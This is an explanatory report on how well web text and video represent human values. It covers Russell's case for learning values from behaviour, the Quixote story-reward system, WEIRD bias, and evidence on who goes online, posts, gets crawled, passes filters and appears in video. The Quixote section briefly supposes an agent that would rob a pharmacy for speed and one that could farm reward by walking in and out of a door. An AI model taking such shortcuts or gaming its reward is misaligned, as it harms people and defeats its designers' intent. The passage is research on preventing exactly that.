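# How Well Web Text and Video Represent Human Values

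## Why would a machine learn human values from text and video?

Value alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that pursue only goals beneficial to people. Programmers cannot solve it by writing a complete set of rules, because there are more ways to do harm in an open world than anyone can list. Some researchers have therefore proposed that machines learn values from what people have already written and filmed, such as novels, news reports, forum arguments and home videos. This material is cheap and plentiful, and it includes situations that no programmer would think to write a rule for.

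Some populations write and film far more than others, so web text and video are not a representative sample of humanity. People also leave much of what they care about unsaid, and what they do say can differ from how they live. A machine that learned its values from this record could end up with the values of the people who produced most of it.

Developers of language models already depend on such a record, whether or not they agree with the proposal. During pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large corpus (a collection of text or video for training). In doing so, it picks up patterns in what people do and condemn, mostly from material that nobody wrote as moral instruction. During post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples, judgements about which of two answers is better, and rewards.

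Here, a value is something a person or group holds to be good or important, such as honesty or loyalty to kin. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and expect of one another. Many norms are tacit, meaning that people follow them without ever putting them into words. A preference is a ranking of outcomes, including outcomes with no moral weight. Stated values are what people say is good or important, and enacted values are what their conduct suggests they put first. It is easy to infer the wrong values from conduct. For example, a son who says family comes before everything but sees his mother twice a year may seem to put something else first, even if he lives far away because his job abroad pays for her medicine.

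### Russell's argument from the written record

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has made probably the best-known case for learning values from behaviour. In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) reduced it to three ideas: a robot's only objective should be to realize human values, it should start out uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. The method he had in mind is inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the machine finds the behaviour that earns the most of it.

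In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell describes a Bayesian way for a machine to infer what people want from what they do. The machine starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for what a person might want, and updates it with each action it observes. Someone who presses buttons on a cash machine and takes the notes is presumably withdrawing money. If he then steps back and repeats this while another person films him, he is more likely an actor.

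Writing gives a machine an enormous stock of observations that people have already made. In his talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Russell described humanity's written record as "a record of humans doing things and other people being upset about it", all of it useful for working out what people prefer. The upset matters because it is evidence of everyone else's preferences, not just those of the people acting. A machine that read the chronicle of a massacre would not have to conclude that people favour massacres, provided somebody also wrote down the horror. If the victims left no writing and nobody wrote on their behalf, the evidence of their upset is missing.

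Novels help too, Russell told the interviewer, because a reader sees characters choose and sometimes learns why. A machine could build a general prior about human preferences from books, then refine it for each individual as it learns, for example, that the person is a vegan or voted for Donald Trump. This limits the harm from a skewed record, since the machine revises the prior using evidence about the actual person. But it would still rely largely on the prior for people it has just met and for people who are affected by its actions but never interact with it.

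Russell would rather not talk about values. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, reproduced in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, he explains that he uses the word in its technical sense, roughly utility, which covers "anything from pizza to paradise". He proposes that machines learn a separate predictive model for each of the billions of people alive. On that account, the values to install are everyone's, person by person, and a record that leaves people out is a problem of missing data.

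He also argues that copying people is not enough. A machine that imitates a man who likes coffee ends up wanting coffee for itself, when the man wanted it to bring him a cup. In the 2023 talk, he says that "Imitation learning is not alignment". The warning applies to pretraining, which is imitation of text on a vast scale.

### Quixote: turning stories into a reward

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech tried to build a system, Quixote, that learns values from stories. It is based on the hypothesis, from *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), that a machine able to understand stories could learn what is "tacitly held by the culture from which the stories originate", including its values. As Riedl puts it in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016), humanity has no user manual, but each society has its collected fiction, in which protagonists act out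 that society's values.

Their standing example is a robot that someone sends to fetch a prescription as fast as possible. Robbing the pharmacy is fastest. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, describe how Quixote steers an agent away from that:

1. Many people each write a short story, in plain language, about the same errand. Software groups sentences of similar meaning into events and throws away any sentence that fits no group.
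2. The software works out which events must precede which and which never occur together. The result is a plot graph. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, define it as G = ⟨E, P, M⟩, where E is the set of events, P the precedence relations between pairs of events and M the pairs that exclude each other.
3. Quixote expands these orderings into a tree in which every path from the root is one acceptable story. The agent keeps track of its place in the tree, so it cannot collect the same reward for ever by walking in and out of a door.
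4. Each event that moves the story forward earns a base reward multiplied by the event's importance, which is the share of the original stories that contain it. In the experiments the base was 10, and anything else cost the agent 1.
5. The agent learns by trial and error, over 200,000 attempts, and fills in for itself the small steps that storytellers skip.

The test took place in Pharmacy World, a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy, where a medical examination fails a quarter of the time. The Quixote agent got its prescription, withdrew cash, paid for the strong drugs and went home. When both examinations failed, it bought the weaker drugs and did not steal. Participants watched replays of this agent beside one rewarded only for coming home with drugs. In 108 comparisons, they found the Quixote agent more humanlike 74 times and the other agent 20 times,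 and called 14 a tie.

The result is decent evidence that a reward built from a tree of stories can steer an agent. It is weak evidence about culture, because the researchers wrote the 213 test stories themselves and matched events to actions by hand. A HuffPost essay about the same research claimed that AI trained on stories cannot behave psychotically except in the most extreme circumstances, but one errand in a grid is too little evidence for that claim.

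Under this design, the rewards depend on the storytellers' culture. Suppose 100 people write a story about a widow who can no longer live alone. In 80 stories the family finds her a care home, and in 20 she moves in with her son. The care home is worth 10 × 0.8 = 8 points and the son's house 2, so an agent that maximizes reward will, other things equal, choose the care home. If the storytellers came from another country, the numbers might be reversed. The software could also remove an arrangement that only one or two storytellers mention, because it treats such rare events as errors.

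Riedl acknowledged this in Georgia Tech's press release of the same title (2016), which quotes him saying that AI must adopt the values "of a particular society". Later, in a session recorded in the National Academies' *Use of Machine Learning for Privacy Ethics*, he said that different cultures will need different agents, which raises the question of who decides what an AI sees, reads and learns.

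### The explicit and the implicit route

Quixote takes the implicit route, inferring values from descriptions of how people behave. Film can serve the same purpose. The explicit route is to learn from moral statements and judgements, such as proverbs, advice columns, verdicts on other people's behaviour, or a code that a developer writes to teach a model. The two routes can teach very different values. A model that learned only from how people behave when they receive gifts would presumably tell white lies about liking them. In the constitution it published for its Claude models, Anthropic writes that many people think it is fine to say they love a gift they dislike, but that Claude should not tell even this white lie.

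Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. The strip therefore both describes conduct and judges it. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, removed the names, trained classifiers on half and tested them on the rest. Their best model, a version of the language model BERT, agreed with the strip on 90.8 per cent of sentences, while twenty human participants agreed with it on 81.8 per cent. Because the model agreed with the strip more often than people did, it probably learned some patterns specific to the strip as well as the norms.

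Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their data model only Western, specifically American, values. The labelling for their transfer tests narrowed this range further. Five US-based workers judged each plot point, taken from an old handbook for writers, and the researchers discarded every plot point on which more than one worker dissented, which cut the set from 900 to 555. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it removes the conduct that people disagree about.

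The implicit route is attractive because it might teach a machine norms that nobody states. Few people have ever needed to be told not to run into a restaurant kitchen and grab the food, to use the HuffPost essay's example. But stories also leave such norms unstated. Riedl points out that a news report of a bank robbery includes what made that robbery newsworthy and skips whatever all bank robberies have in common. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) adds that stories may lack the detail to describe something as intricate as driving a car.

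Video could supply some of what writers leave out, such as the fact that people kick balls but not bricks. The most thorough approach would be to put sensors everywhere and parse the footage, which Riedl described at the National Academies session as neither realistic nor desirable. So a machine can learn only from what people chose to film.

Researchers have also begun to combine the two routes. *Story Morals* (Hobson, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used language models to extract the lessons that stories convey, turning described conduct into explicit statements.

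### WEIRD societies and the World Values Survey

The most likely skew is toward societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). *The Weirdest People in the World?*, a 2010 review by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, popularized the acronym. Psychologists had drawn most of their subjects from such societies, often from their own undergraduates, and had generalized the results to all humans. The review compared those results with the available data from other societies, on matters from visual illusions to fairness in dividing money, and found that WEIRD subjects were often at the far end of the range. The label is loose, since Japan fits every term except "Western", but the same concern about generalizing from an unrepresentative sample applies to a web corpus.

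Judging whether web text and video give a skewed picture of human values requires a separate measurement of those values. Researchers who test language models often use the World Values Survey (WVS), which since 1981 has repeatedly asked national samples of adults about religion, family, work, politics and trust, covering about 100 countries in total. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten of its measures into a cultural map with two axes. The axis from traditional to secular draws on answers about the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, abortion, and whether children should learn obedience or independence. The axis from survival to self-expression draws on whether people put economic and physical security ahead of having a say, and on trust, happiness, acceptance of homosexuality and willingness to sign petitions. Each country appears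 as a dot at its average position. Sweden is far towards the secular and self-expressive corner, and the United States is more traditional than most of western Europe. The map records stated values, and an average hides disagreement within a country. The survey's great advantage over web data is that it includes people who would never post anything, because interviewers seek them out.

### From humanity to a training set

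The seventh wave of the World Values Survey, from 2017 to 2022, included a question on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. This norm is a useful example to trace. In a hypothetical rural district, nearly every family cares for its old people at home, while in a distant city most families use care homes or paid carers.

Whose values appear in web text and video depends first on who is online. For example, the people in a district who know most about home care are the old and the relatives who wash and feed them. If the only phone in the house belongs to someone else, they have no way to put their experience on the web. Only some of those who are online post or film, and a woman who has been up since four caring for her mother-in-law has little time for it. Her nephew in the city may well write about the family, and then the web will contain his account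 rather than hers.

People also choose what to record. In a district where grandmothers normally live with their families, nobody mentions the arrangement because everyone takes it for granted. In cities, people compare care homes, confess their guilt on forums and argue with their siblings about the cost. This gap between how often something happens and how often people mention it is called reporting bias, and it may leave the least text about a norm where that norm is strongest. Video has a similar bias, since a family will film a grandmother's ninetieth birthday but would be ashamed to film her being bathed.

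Next, a program called a crawler collects material by following links and copying pages. It can reach the public forum and the care-home directory, but not the family's voice messages or the private group where the district's women swap advice. Finally, developers select languages, delete duplicates and drop pages that their software rates as poor. This filtering can remove a post in a regional language with irregular spelling but keep a care-home company's polished brochure.

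A model trained on the result would probably still learn that many families care for their parents at home. But it might learn this mainly as outsiders describe it, with home care as a custom of other places and choosing a care provider as the norm.

Statisticians call the general problem selection bias, which is error that arises because what enters a sample depends on the thing being measured. Here, carers with heavier duties have less time to write about them. The losses also multiply across the steps. Suppose two populations are equal in size, and an experience from the first has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each of the five steps, while one from the second has a 50 per cent chance. About 33 per cent of the first population's experiences reach the corpus (0.8⁵), compared with about 3 per cent of the second's (0.5⁵). The overall ratio is more than ten to one, although the ratio at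 each step is only 1.6 to one. Fixing one step does not undo the losses at the others. A developer who stopped discarding regional languages would recover only the posts that someone had had time to write and a crawler had reached.

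## Whose writing ends up in the training text?

Researchers have counted people or pages at four of the steps by which writing reaches a training set: going online, posting, crawling and filtering. They have good data on who has internet access but patchy data on who writes. Hardly any of the counts measure values, so evidence that a group wrote more is not enough to show that its values dominate.

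### Who is online

About 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Another 2 billion are offline. The regional figures below come from ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), and the other figures are for 2026.

| Group | Share using the internet |
|---|---|
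| High-income countries | 93% |
| Low-income countries | 32% |
| Men | 79% |
| Women | 74% |
| Aged 15 to 24 | 86% |
| Everyone else | 74% |
| Urban residents | 82% |
| Rural residents | 63% |
| Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States | 88–93% |
| Asia-Pacific | 77% |
| Arab States | 70% |
| Africa | 36% |

These are estimates, and ITU revises them every year. The 2025 edition put low-income countries at 23 per cent, nine points below the new figure. A single year's growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A revision, or countries moving between income groups, seems more plausible.

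The definition of a user is also broad. ITU's standard measure counts anyone who has gone online in the past three months, so a woman who watched two videos on her son's phone counts the same as a full-time blogger. In low-income countries, only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, and ITU puts average monthly traffic per mobile broadband subscription there at 3.4 gigabytes, compared with 20 in high-income countries. The age figures don't show how many old people are online, because "everyone else" includes small children as well as grandparents.

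Unequal internet access alone would produce a fairly mild skew on some dimensions, such as gender. If everyone online wrote the same amount, women would write about 48 per cent of the web. The gap in access between rich and poor countries is much larger, at nearly three to one.

### Who posts

Some people post far more online than others. In *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed US adults with Twitter accounts and then looked at their tweets. The most active tenth wrote 80 per cent of the tweets. The median user tweeted twice a month, while the median user in the most active tenth tweeted 138 times a month. Users in that tenth were more likely than others to be women and to tweet about politics.

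Wikipedia skews the other way, towards men, and its skew matters more because nearly every developer trains on it. A 2008 survey found that 12.7 per cent of its editors were women, but it reached only people who chose to answer. Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw's *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (2013) used a separate survey of Wikipedia's American readers to estimate who tends to respond, and raised the figure to 16.1 per cent. Later surveys by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, have mostly put the share between 10 and 15 per cent. The gap in internet access between men and women is far too small to explain any of these figures.

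Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums, has influenced training text out of proportion to its size. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2 in 2019 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping those whose link had received at least three points in the site's voting. Reddit users thus selected the text even when they had not written it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 Pew survey in which 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. That survey is now a decade old, and Reddit's audience has grown a great deal since.

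Developers can then give a small source more weight by training the model on it repeatedly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, shows that an enlarged version of the Reddit-linked collection supplied about 4 per cent of the available text but 22 per cent of the text used in training. Wikipedia supplied 0.6 per cent of the available text and 3 per cent of the text used in training. So a page that Reddit users had approved of counted for several times as much as an ordinary web page of the same length.

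This evidence covers a handful of platforms and is mostly American. It also reveals little about the bulk of a web corpus, much of which has no individual author in any useful sense, such as product pages, company brochures, news agency copy and patents. Nobody appears to have surveyed the people whose writing makes up a web-scale training set. The surveys do show that a platform's writing can come from a much smaller group than its readers, and that the groups overrepresented among writers differ by platform.

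### What the crawler collects

Most openly documented training sets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has been copying public web pages since 2008. Its crawler misses private groups and messages. It also obeys site owners who ask it to stay away, and many more owners now do so. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined C4, a widely used set that Google drew from a 2019 crawl. It estimated that owners had come to restrict about 5 per cent of C4's text, and over a quarter of the text from its most important sources.

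English is by far the most common language in what remains. W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026) reported English on 49.7 per cent of websites with a known content language, and on 59.8 per cent of the thousand highest-ranked. Spanish and German came next, at 6.0 per cent each, according to W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by ranking* (2026). Common Crawl's own statistics show that English has made up roughly 45 per cent of the pages in its recent crawls, and that no other language has reached 7 per cent.

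These counts depend heavily on whether they measure websites or pages. W3Techs usually judges a site by its home page, so a dental practice's ten-page site and a forum with ten million posts each count once. By the firm's figures for late 2025, 1.1 per cent of websites used Chinese, while around 5 per cent of Common Crawl's pages are in Chinese. Estimates of English's share of all websites run from 20 to 50 per cent, so the familiar claim that English makes up half the web is at the top of the range.

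Whether half is too large a share for English depends on what it is compared with. About 1.5 billion people, or 18 per cent of the world's population, speak English as a first or second language. Native speakers make up only about 5 per cent of the world's population. Hindi has some 600 million speakers, around 7 per cent of the world's population, but accounts for roughly 0.2 per cent of Common Crawl's pages.

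The natural comparison would be with internet users by language, but the figures for them are poor. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) compares the share of English prompts in a sample of 600 chatbot conversations, 76.3 per cent, with the share of English speakers among internet users, 25.9 per cent, which it attributes to ITU. The second figure almost certainly does not come from ITU. The paper's shares for five languages match a table for 31 March 2020 published by Internet World Stats, a private website: English 25.9 per cent, Chinese 19.4, Spanish 7.9, Arabic 5.2 and Indonesian 4.3.

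The 2020 table is a weak baseline for 2026. It covers 4.6 billion users, and some 1.7 billion more people are online now. It also counts each person under a single language, since its shares add up to 100 per cent, so a Nigerian who speaks Yoruba at home and writes English online can appear in only one row. Any ratio of English text to English users based on this table is therefore rough, though the chatbot sample's 76 per cent would be too high on any reasonable estimate of English users.

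### Where the pages come from

Counting languages doesn't show where the text was written, which matters for concerns about WEIRD societies. In the largest attempt to find out, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (*FineWeb-CLaR*, 2026) tried to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. These are open training sets built from Common Crawl, the first in English and the second in other languages.

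They used only the web address, not the text. Their software looks first for an explicit country setting in the address, then checks the site against a table of 1.3 million known sites and parts of sites, and finally falls back on clues such as a national ending (.de or .br). They built the table by comparing addresses in old crawls with the language and country settings on the pages.

The method assigned a country to 25.6 per cent of the documents, about 7.9 billion, and left the other 23 billion unlabelled. Only 7.7 per cent of the documents received a label in the highest confidence tier.

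A web address is a poor guide to where an author lives. Suppose a nurse from Kerala, working in Dubai, writes about her mother's care on a forum with a .com address whose pages come from a server in Frankfurt. The address has no country ending, the server is in Germany, the forum's owner may have registered it in Delaware, and her readers are mostly in India. Some national endings are also unreliable, since companies everywhere buy .ai addresses, which belong to Anguilla, and .tv addresses, which belong to Tuvalu. Al Ghussin and colleagues took samples of 1,000 addresses from each confidence tier and compared their country labels with the server's country and the country declared in the page's code. In the top tier, the labels matched the server's country in 21.9 per cent of cases and the declared country in 41.4 per cent. They advise against treating the labels as evidence of where authors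 or readers live.

American text is probably overrepresented among the 23 billion documents with no country label. British English is the largest labelled group, at 1.33 billion documents, but it would be very surprising if Britain published more English pages than the United States. British pages are probably labelled more often because British sites tend to use .uk, while American ones use .com. If so, the labelled quarter understates the American share.

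With those cautions, the coverage is extremely uneven. The number of documents varies between world regions by a factor of more than a hundred. Population differences explain some of this, but individual cases are harder to explain that way. The team found 546 documents in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, that they could place in Malawi. There are about 2.4 million British English documents for each of these, although Britain has about three times Malawi's population and several times its rate of internet use, which might suggest a ratio in the tens. More Chichewa pages may be among the unlabelled documents, and Malawians also write in English, but neither seems likely to account for a gap of that size.

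Many of these collections also come from very few websites. Al Ghussin and colleagues modelled the topics of 5,954 "locales", combinations of a language and a country, such as Arabic in Egypt. In 34 per cent of them, more than half of the documents came from a single domain. In 83 locales, every document did, and the domain was typically a multilingual portal or a content farm (a site that mass-produces pages to earn advertising money) filled with machine translation. A developer who only counted documents would think such a locale was covered, even though its text reflects one publisher's choices.

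The paper also sorts this material by cultural subject, but these results deserve less trust. Within each locale, software grouped up to 10,000 documents into topics, and other software assigned each topic to one of 14 categories, including knowledge, norms, dialects and several kinds of values. Two annotators also categorised 100 topics by hand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.25, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled on a category for 85 of the topics, and the final automatic labels matched their choice for 22.4 per cent of those.

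Low agreement between the humans suggests that the task is ill-defined. The topic "Restaurant Dining" in American English ended up under "Concepts", and "Christian Religion" under general values. Even a correct label would identify only a text's subject. A sermon and an attack on the church could both fall under the topic of religion, and a machine would learn opposite lessons from them.

The paper's most reassuring result is that all 266 combinations of region and category have at least some coverage. The threshold was 50 documents, in a collection of 30.9 billion. An earlier analysis with a much smaller sample of the English documents had shown gaps throughout the Caribbean. Restoring the full English set filled those gaps, while the amount of text in the region's main non-English languages stayed the same.

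### What the filters keep

Developers discard most of the text in raw crawls, which are full of spam, menus and error messages. Their filtering rules also remove some people's writing more than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, from which Google had deleted every page containing any word on a public list of obscenities and sexual terms. The researchers estimated that the list removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2 per cent of those in white American English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also especially likely to be removed, and the researchers found by manual check that a substantial minority of them contained nothing sexual or offensive.

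The same study located the servers behind a sample of C4's pages. Just over half were in the United States. India, with one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 per cent as many. Server location has the weaknesses already described, and a Nigerian business may well rent server space in Virginia. Nigeria's true share must therefore be higher, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to match the country's share of English speakers.

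Word lists are crude, so many developers instead train a classifier on examples of good text and keep the pages itscores as similar. For GPT-3, OpenAI's good examples were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores did not track factual accuracy or literary acclaim, so it is hard to defend the pattern as a side effect of selecting better writing.

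The skew in who posts therefore enters GPT-3's training more than once. Text from Wikipedia and from pages linked on Reddit is in the data directly, is repeated during training, and sets the standard that every other page has to meet. The examples used to define good text have changed since 2020. DataComp-LM, a large open comparison of filtering methods from 2024, got its best results with a classifier whose good examples included answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The new filter may not favour the same schools as the old one, but it still favours text that resembles what a particular group of people wrote and liked.

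*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used a broader sample than high school newspapers, collecting 10.3 million web pages on which website creators describe themselves. The researchers extracted the creators' interests, occupations and other roles, and locations, then applied ten filters of the kind developers use and checked whose sites survived. Some quality classifiers favored certain topics regardless of who wrote about them. Software meant to keep only English also missed English pages from some parts of the world. This is probably the best available evidence on filtering and authorship because the creators supplied the information about who they were, but it covers only people who have a website and chose to describe themselves on it.

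Even within English, the training text leans American. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", and counted them in six training corpora. For each pair, they calculated the American form's share of uses. American spellings accounted for 73 per cent of uses in Wikipedia, 75 per cent in C4 and 87 per cent in a collection of books. For differences in vocabulary, such as "apartment" and "flat", the American share was lower, at 61 to 75 per cent. The collections used for post-training also lean American.

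British forms can reasonably be taken to represent more than Britain, because schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia largely use them. Many people outside America, however, write "color" because their spellchecker corrects "colour". Whether 75 per cent is too high again depends on the baseline, since the United States has about two-thirds of the world's native English speakers but only about a fifth of all English speakers. The audit also measures finished corpora, so it cannot separate the effect of filters from the effect of who wrote the pages.

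Filters can also let through text that only appears to correct the skew. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues collected 6.4 billion sentences, in 90 languages, that occur on the web in more than one language. They found that 57.1 per cent of these existed in at least three languages. This figure covers only sentences with a translation, though journalists sometimes misreported it as the share of the whole web that is machine-made. Sentences that appeared in many languages tended to be short, simple and low in quality, and to be badly translated, which suggests cheap software. The researchers concluded that publishers had probably written much of this material in English to attract advertising and then translated it in bulk.

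In languages with little text of their own, such pages make up a large part of what is on the web. A model may therefore learn Xhosa partly from translations of English articles about losing weight. Projects that gather more text in neglected languages need a way to exclude this material. Otherwise, much of the Xhosa text they add won't express views that a Xhosa speaker would recognize as their own.

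### Skewed language, skewed place, skewed values

Web text could over-represent certain languages, certain places, or certain values, and each of these is a separate claim. People often skip from the first to the third when they infer that the web reflects American values because half of it is in English. The evidence that the text over-represents certain languages is very strong. The claim about places is also well supported, but nobody can reliably estimate the size of that imbalance while three-quarters of the documents have no known location.

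A text's language is a loose guide to where it comes from, so knowing that a corpus is mostly in English does not tell us whose daily life it describes. Indians, Nigerians and Filipinos write a great deal of English, and machine translation produces Xhosa pages that no Xhosa speaker wrote. Al Ghussin and colleagues also compared the subject matter of locales that share a language, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). English text from India and the United States differed by 0.071, and Arabic text from Egypt and Morocco by 0.079. These differences are small and based on the weak topic labels, but they are too large to be noise, because random halves of the same locale usually differed by less than 0.002.

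Where writers live is also a loose guide to the values in their text, because the same geographic skew can distort those values a lot or not at all. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 40 per cent of adults in the first and 80 per cent in the second think that grown children owe their parents long-term care. The true figure for both together is 60 per cent. If the first country writes 90 per cent of the pages and each country's writers are typical of it, only 44 per cent of what they write will support the duty (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80), 16 points below the true figure. If the two countries had agreed about parental care, the same 90 to 10 split would not have changed the percentage.

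The writers may not be typical of their country. If those in the second country are mostly young people in cities, of whom only 50 per cent believe in the duty, support in the text falls to 41 per cent. Balancing the two countries at half each raises it only to 45 per cent, still 15 points below the true figure, because this gives more weight to a group that was unrepresentative of its own country. A corpus could be perfectly balanced by language and place and still badly misrepresent what people value.

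Pew asked the Twitter users it studied about their opinions as well as counting their tweets. Among those users, 66 per cent said that immigrants strengthen the United States, compared with 57 per cent of American adults in general, even though both groups live in the same country and mostly write in the same language. Pew found this difference only because it had asked people what they thought, and nobody has done the same for the people whose writing makes up a web-scale corpus.

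## Whose lives are recorded on video?

Video might avoid several of the problems with web text. For example, people can make a video without being able to read or write. In *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive*, Zuckerman and McGrady (2026) mention a colleague who is investigating whether this helps explain why people in South Asia send friends and relatives short videos over WhatsApp.

Video also shows conduct directly. A writer has to decide to mention that his grandmother lives with the family, but a video of a birthday dinner will show her at the table even if no one meant to record that. In principle, video could preserve unspoken norms, and values people show through their actions, that text leaves out.

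Zuckerman and McGrady call such records accidental archives. One of their examples is a collection of about 100,000 faulty prints from 1985 to 1988 that a Hungarian state photo developer held back from customers. The rejects show plain public buildings and private rooms full of colour and pattern, which a curated archive would probably have missed. They argue that YouTube is also an accidental archive. But people and software make choices at every step between someone's life and a video dataset, while nobody chose the Hungarian prints for their appeal.

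### Who can film and post

Phone ownership is a rough guide to who can film, and in low-income countries many people have no phone. Those who have one may not have enough mobile data to post much video. A minute of high-definition phone video can take up 100 megabytes before an app compresses it. At that size, posting a minute a day would use about 3 gigabytes a month. According to ITU, the average mobile broadband subscription in low-income countries uses 3.4 gigabytes a month in total.

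Videos on TikTok nevertheless come from a wide range of countries. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) worked out how TikTok numbers its posts, which let them request almost every post from one hour in April 2024 and from one minute of each hour of a day. The number of posts per country followed population fairly closely (R² = 0.69, where 1 is a perfect fit). However, national populations range from tens of thousands to over a billion, so this fit can still hide large differences in posts per person. Monaco, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all rich countries, posted the most per person.

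China, India and Cuba posted the least, probably because of government restrictions. TikTok is not officially available in China, India banned it in 2020, and Cuba heavily restricts the internet. Before the ban, India was one of TikTok's main sources of video. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) used TikTok's official interface for researchers and found that India and Southeast Asia stood out in a sample covering several years. Steel and colleagues cite evidence that this interface is unreliable, but the fall in Indian posts is probably real, because Hindi video grew very quickly on YouTube after the ban.

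McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, found that 51 per cent of the Hindi videos in a random sample of YouTube were uploaded in 2023, compared with 26 to 31 per cent of the English, Spanish and Russian ones. They think people leaving TikTok, which India banned in 2020, account for much of the growth in Hindi uploads. A developer who collected video only from TikTok after the ban would miss nearly all of Indian life, even though Hindi speakers were uploading more video to YouTube.

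### What people film and what stays public

Random samples of YouTube are hard to get because the company does not provide them. Each video has one of about 18 quintillion possible identifiers. McGrady, Zuckerman and their team first guessed identifiers at random, which took more than a billion guesses per video found. After months of computing, they had about 10,000 videos. To compare four languages, they collected 246,381 videos with a faster method that exploits an oddity in YouTube's search.

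Many uploaders were not trying to reach a wide audience. Zuckerman and McGrady found advertisements for used cars, condominium board meetings, homework, family birthdays and religious ceremonies at home. But *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, 2023) reports that when the team sorted some of the videos by hand, nearly 30 per cent were about video games and about 3 per cent were religious. A large part of YouTube therefore shows what happens in a game and little of how people treat one another at home or at work.

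The most common kind of TikTok video that Steel and colleagues identified was a person talking to the camera. Such a video has much the same weakness as text, since it mainly records what someone chose to say. People may also behave better than usual when they know they are being filmed.

Steel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect children, and estimated that they appear in 18 per cent of TikTok videos (95 per cent confidence interval: 13 to 25 per cent). The share differed between countries even after the researchers allowed for how many children each country has. One possible reason they give is that norms about sharing children's pictures vary. If so, the footage has a selection bias that more cameras would not fix. Parents who think it wrong to post videos of their children leave little evidence of how they bring them up, so a model would learn about child-rearing mainly from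 parents who are comfortable posting such videos.

Much of what people post soon becomes unavailable. TikTok users created about 12 million posts in the hour that Steel and colleagues studied, but only about 5 million were still accessible when the researchers collected them. About 23 per cent of the posts had been deleted, and another 23 per cent were visible only to the person who posted them. The random samples of YouTube also exclude private and unlisted videos.

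Some videos of family life are public, perhaps by accident, because YouTube makes videos public by default. Among the four languages compared, Hindi videos were the most likely to have no views or only one, but the least likely to have no likes. Zuckerman and McGrady suspect that people make many of the Hindi videos for friends and relatives, and they found terms of endearment in the comments. If they are right, much of the everyday Indian life on YouTube is in videos that hardly anyone watches.

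### Popular videos and random ones

Whether a model learns from such videos depends on how developers select them. The median YouTube video has 41 views, and only about 4 per cent have more than 10,000. In the four-language sample, the most-viewed 0.1 per cent of videos received 54 per cent of all views in English and 79 per cent in Hindi. If a developer picked videos in proportion to their views, more than half of the picks in either language would come from this 0.1 per cent.

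Popularity also changes the mix of languages, but not always in favour of English. Zuckerman and McGrady put English at 28 per cent of all YouTube videos, though estimates range from 20 to 40 per cent depending on the language-detection software. Pew Research Center's *Popular YouTube channels produced a vast amount of content* (2019) put it at 60 per cent of the 500 most-viewed videos in January 2019. But according to the same Pew research, cited by McGrady and colleagues, only 17 per cent of the videos posted in one week by channels with at least 250,000 subscribers were entirely in English. The dates and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that English dominates the biggest global hits, while popular channels as a group are more multilingual. A dataset of "popular" videos could therefore contain more or less English than YouTube as a whole, depending on how its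 makers define popularity.

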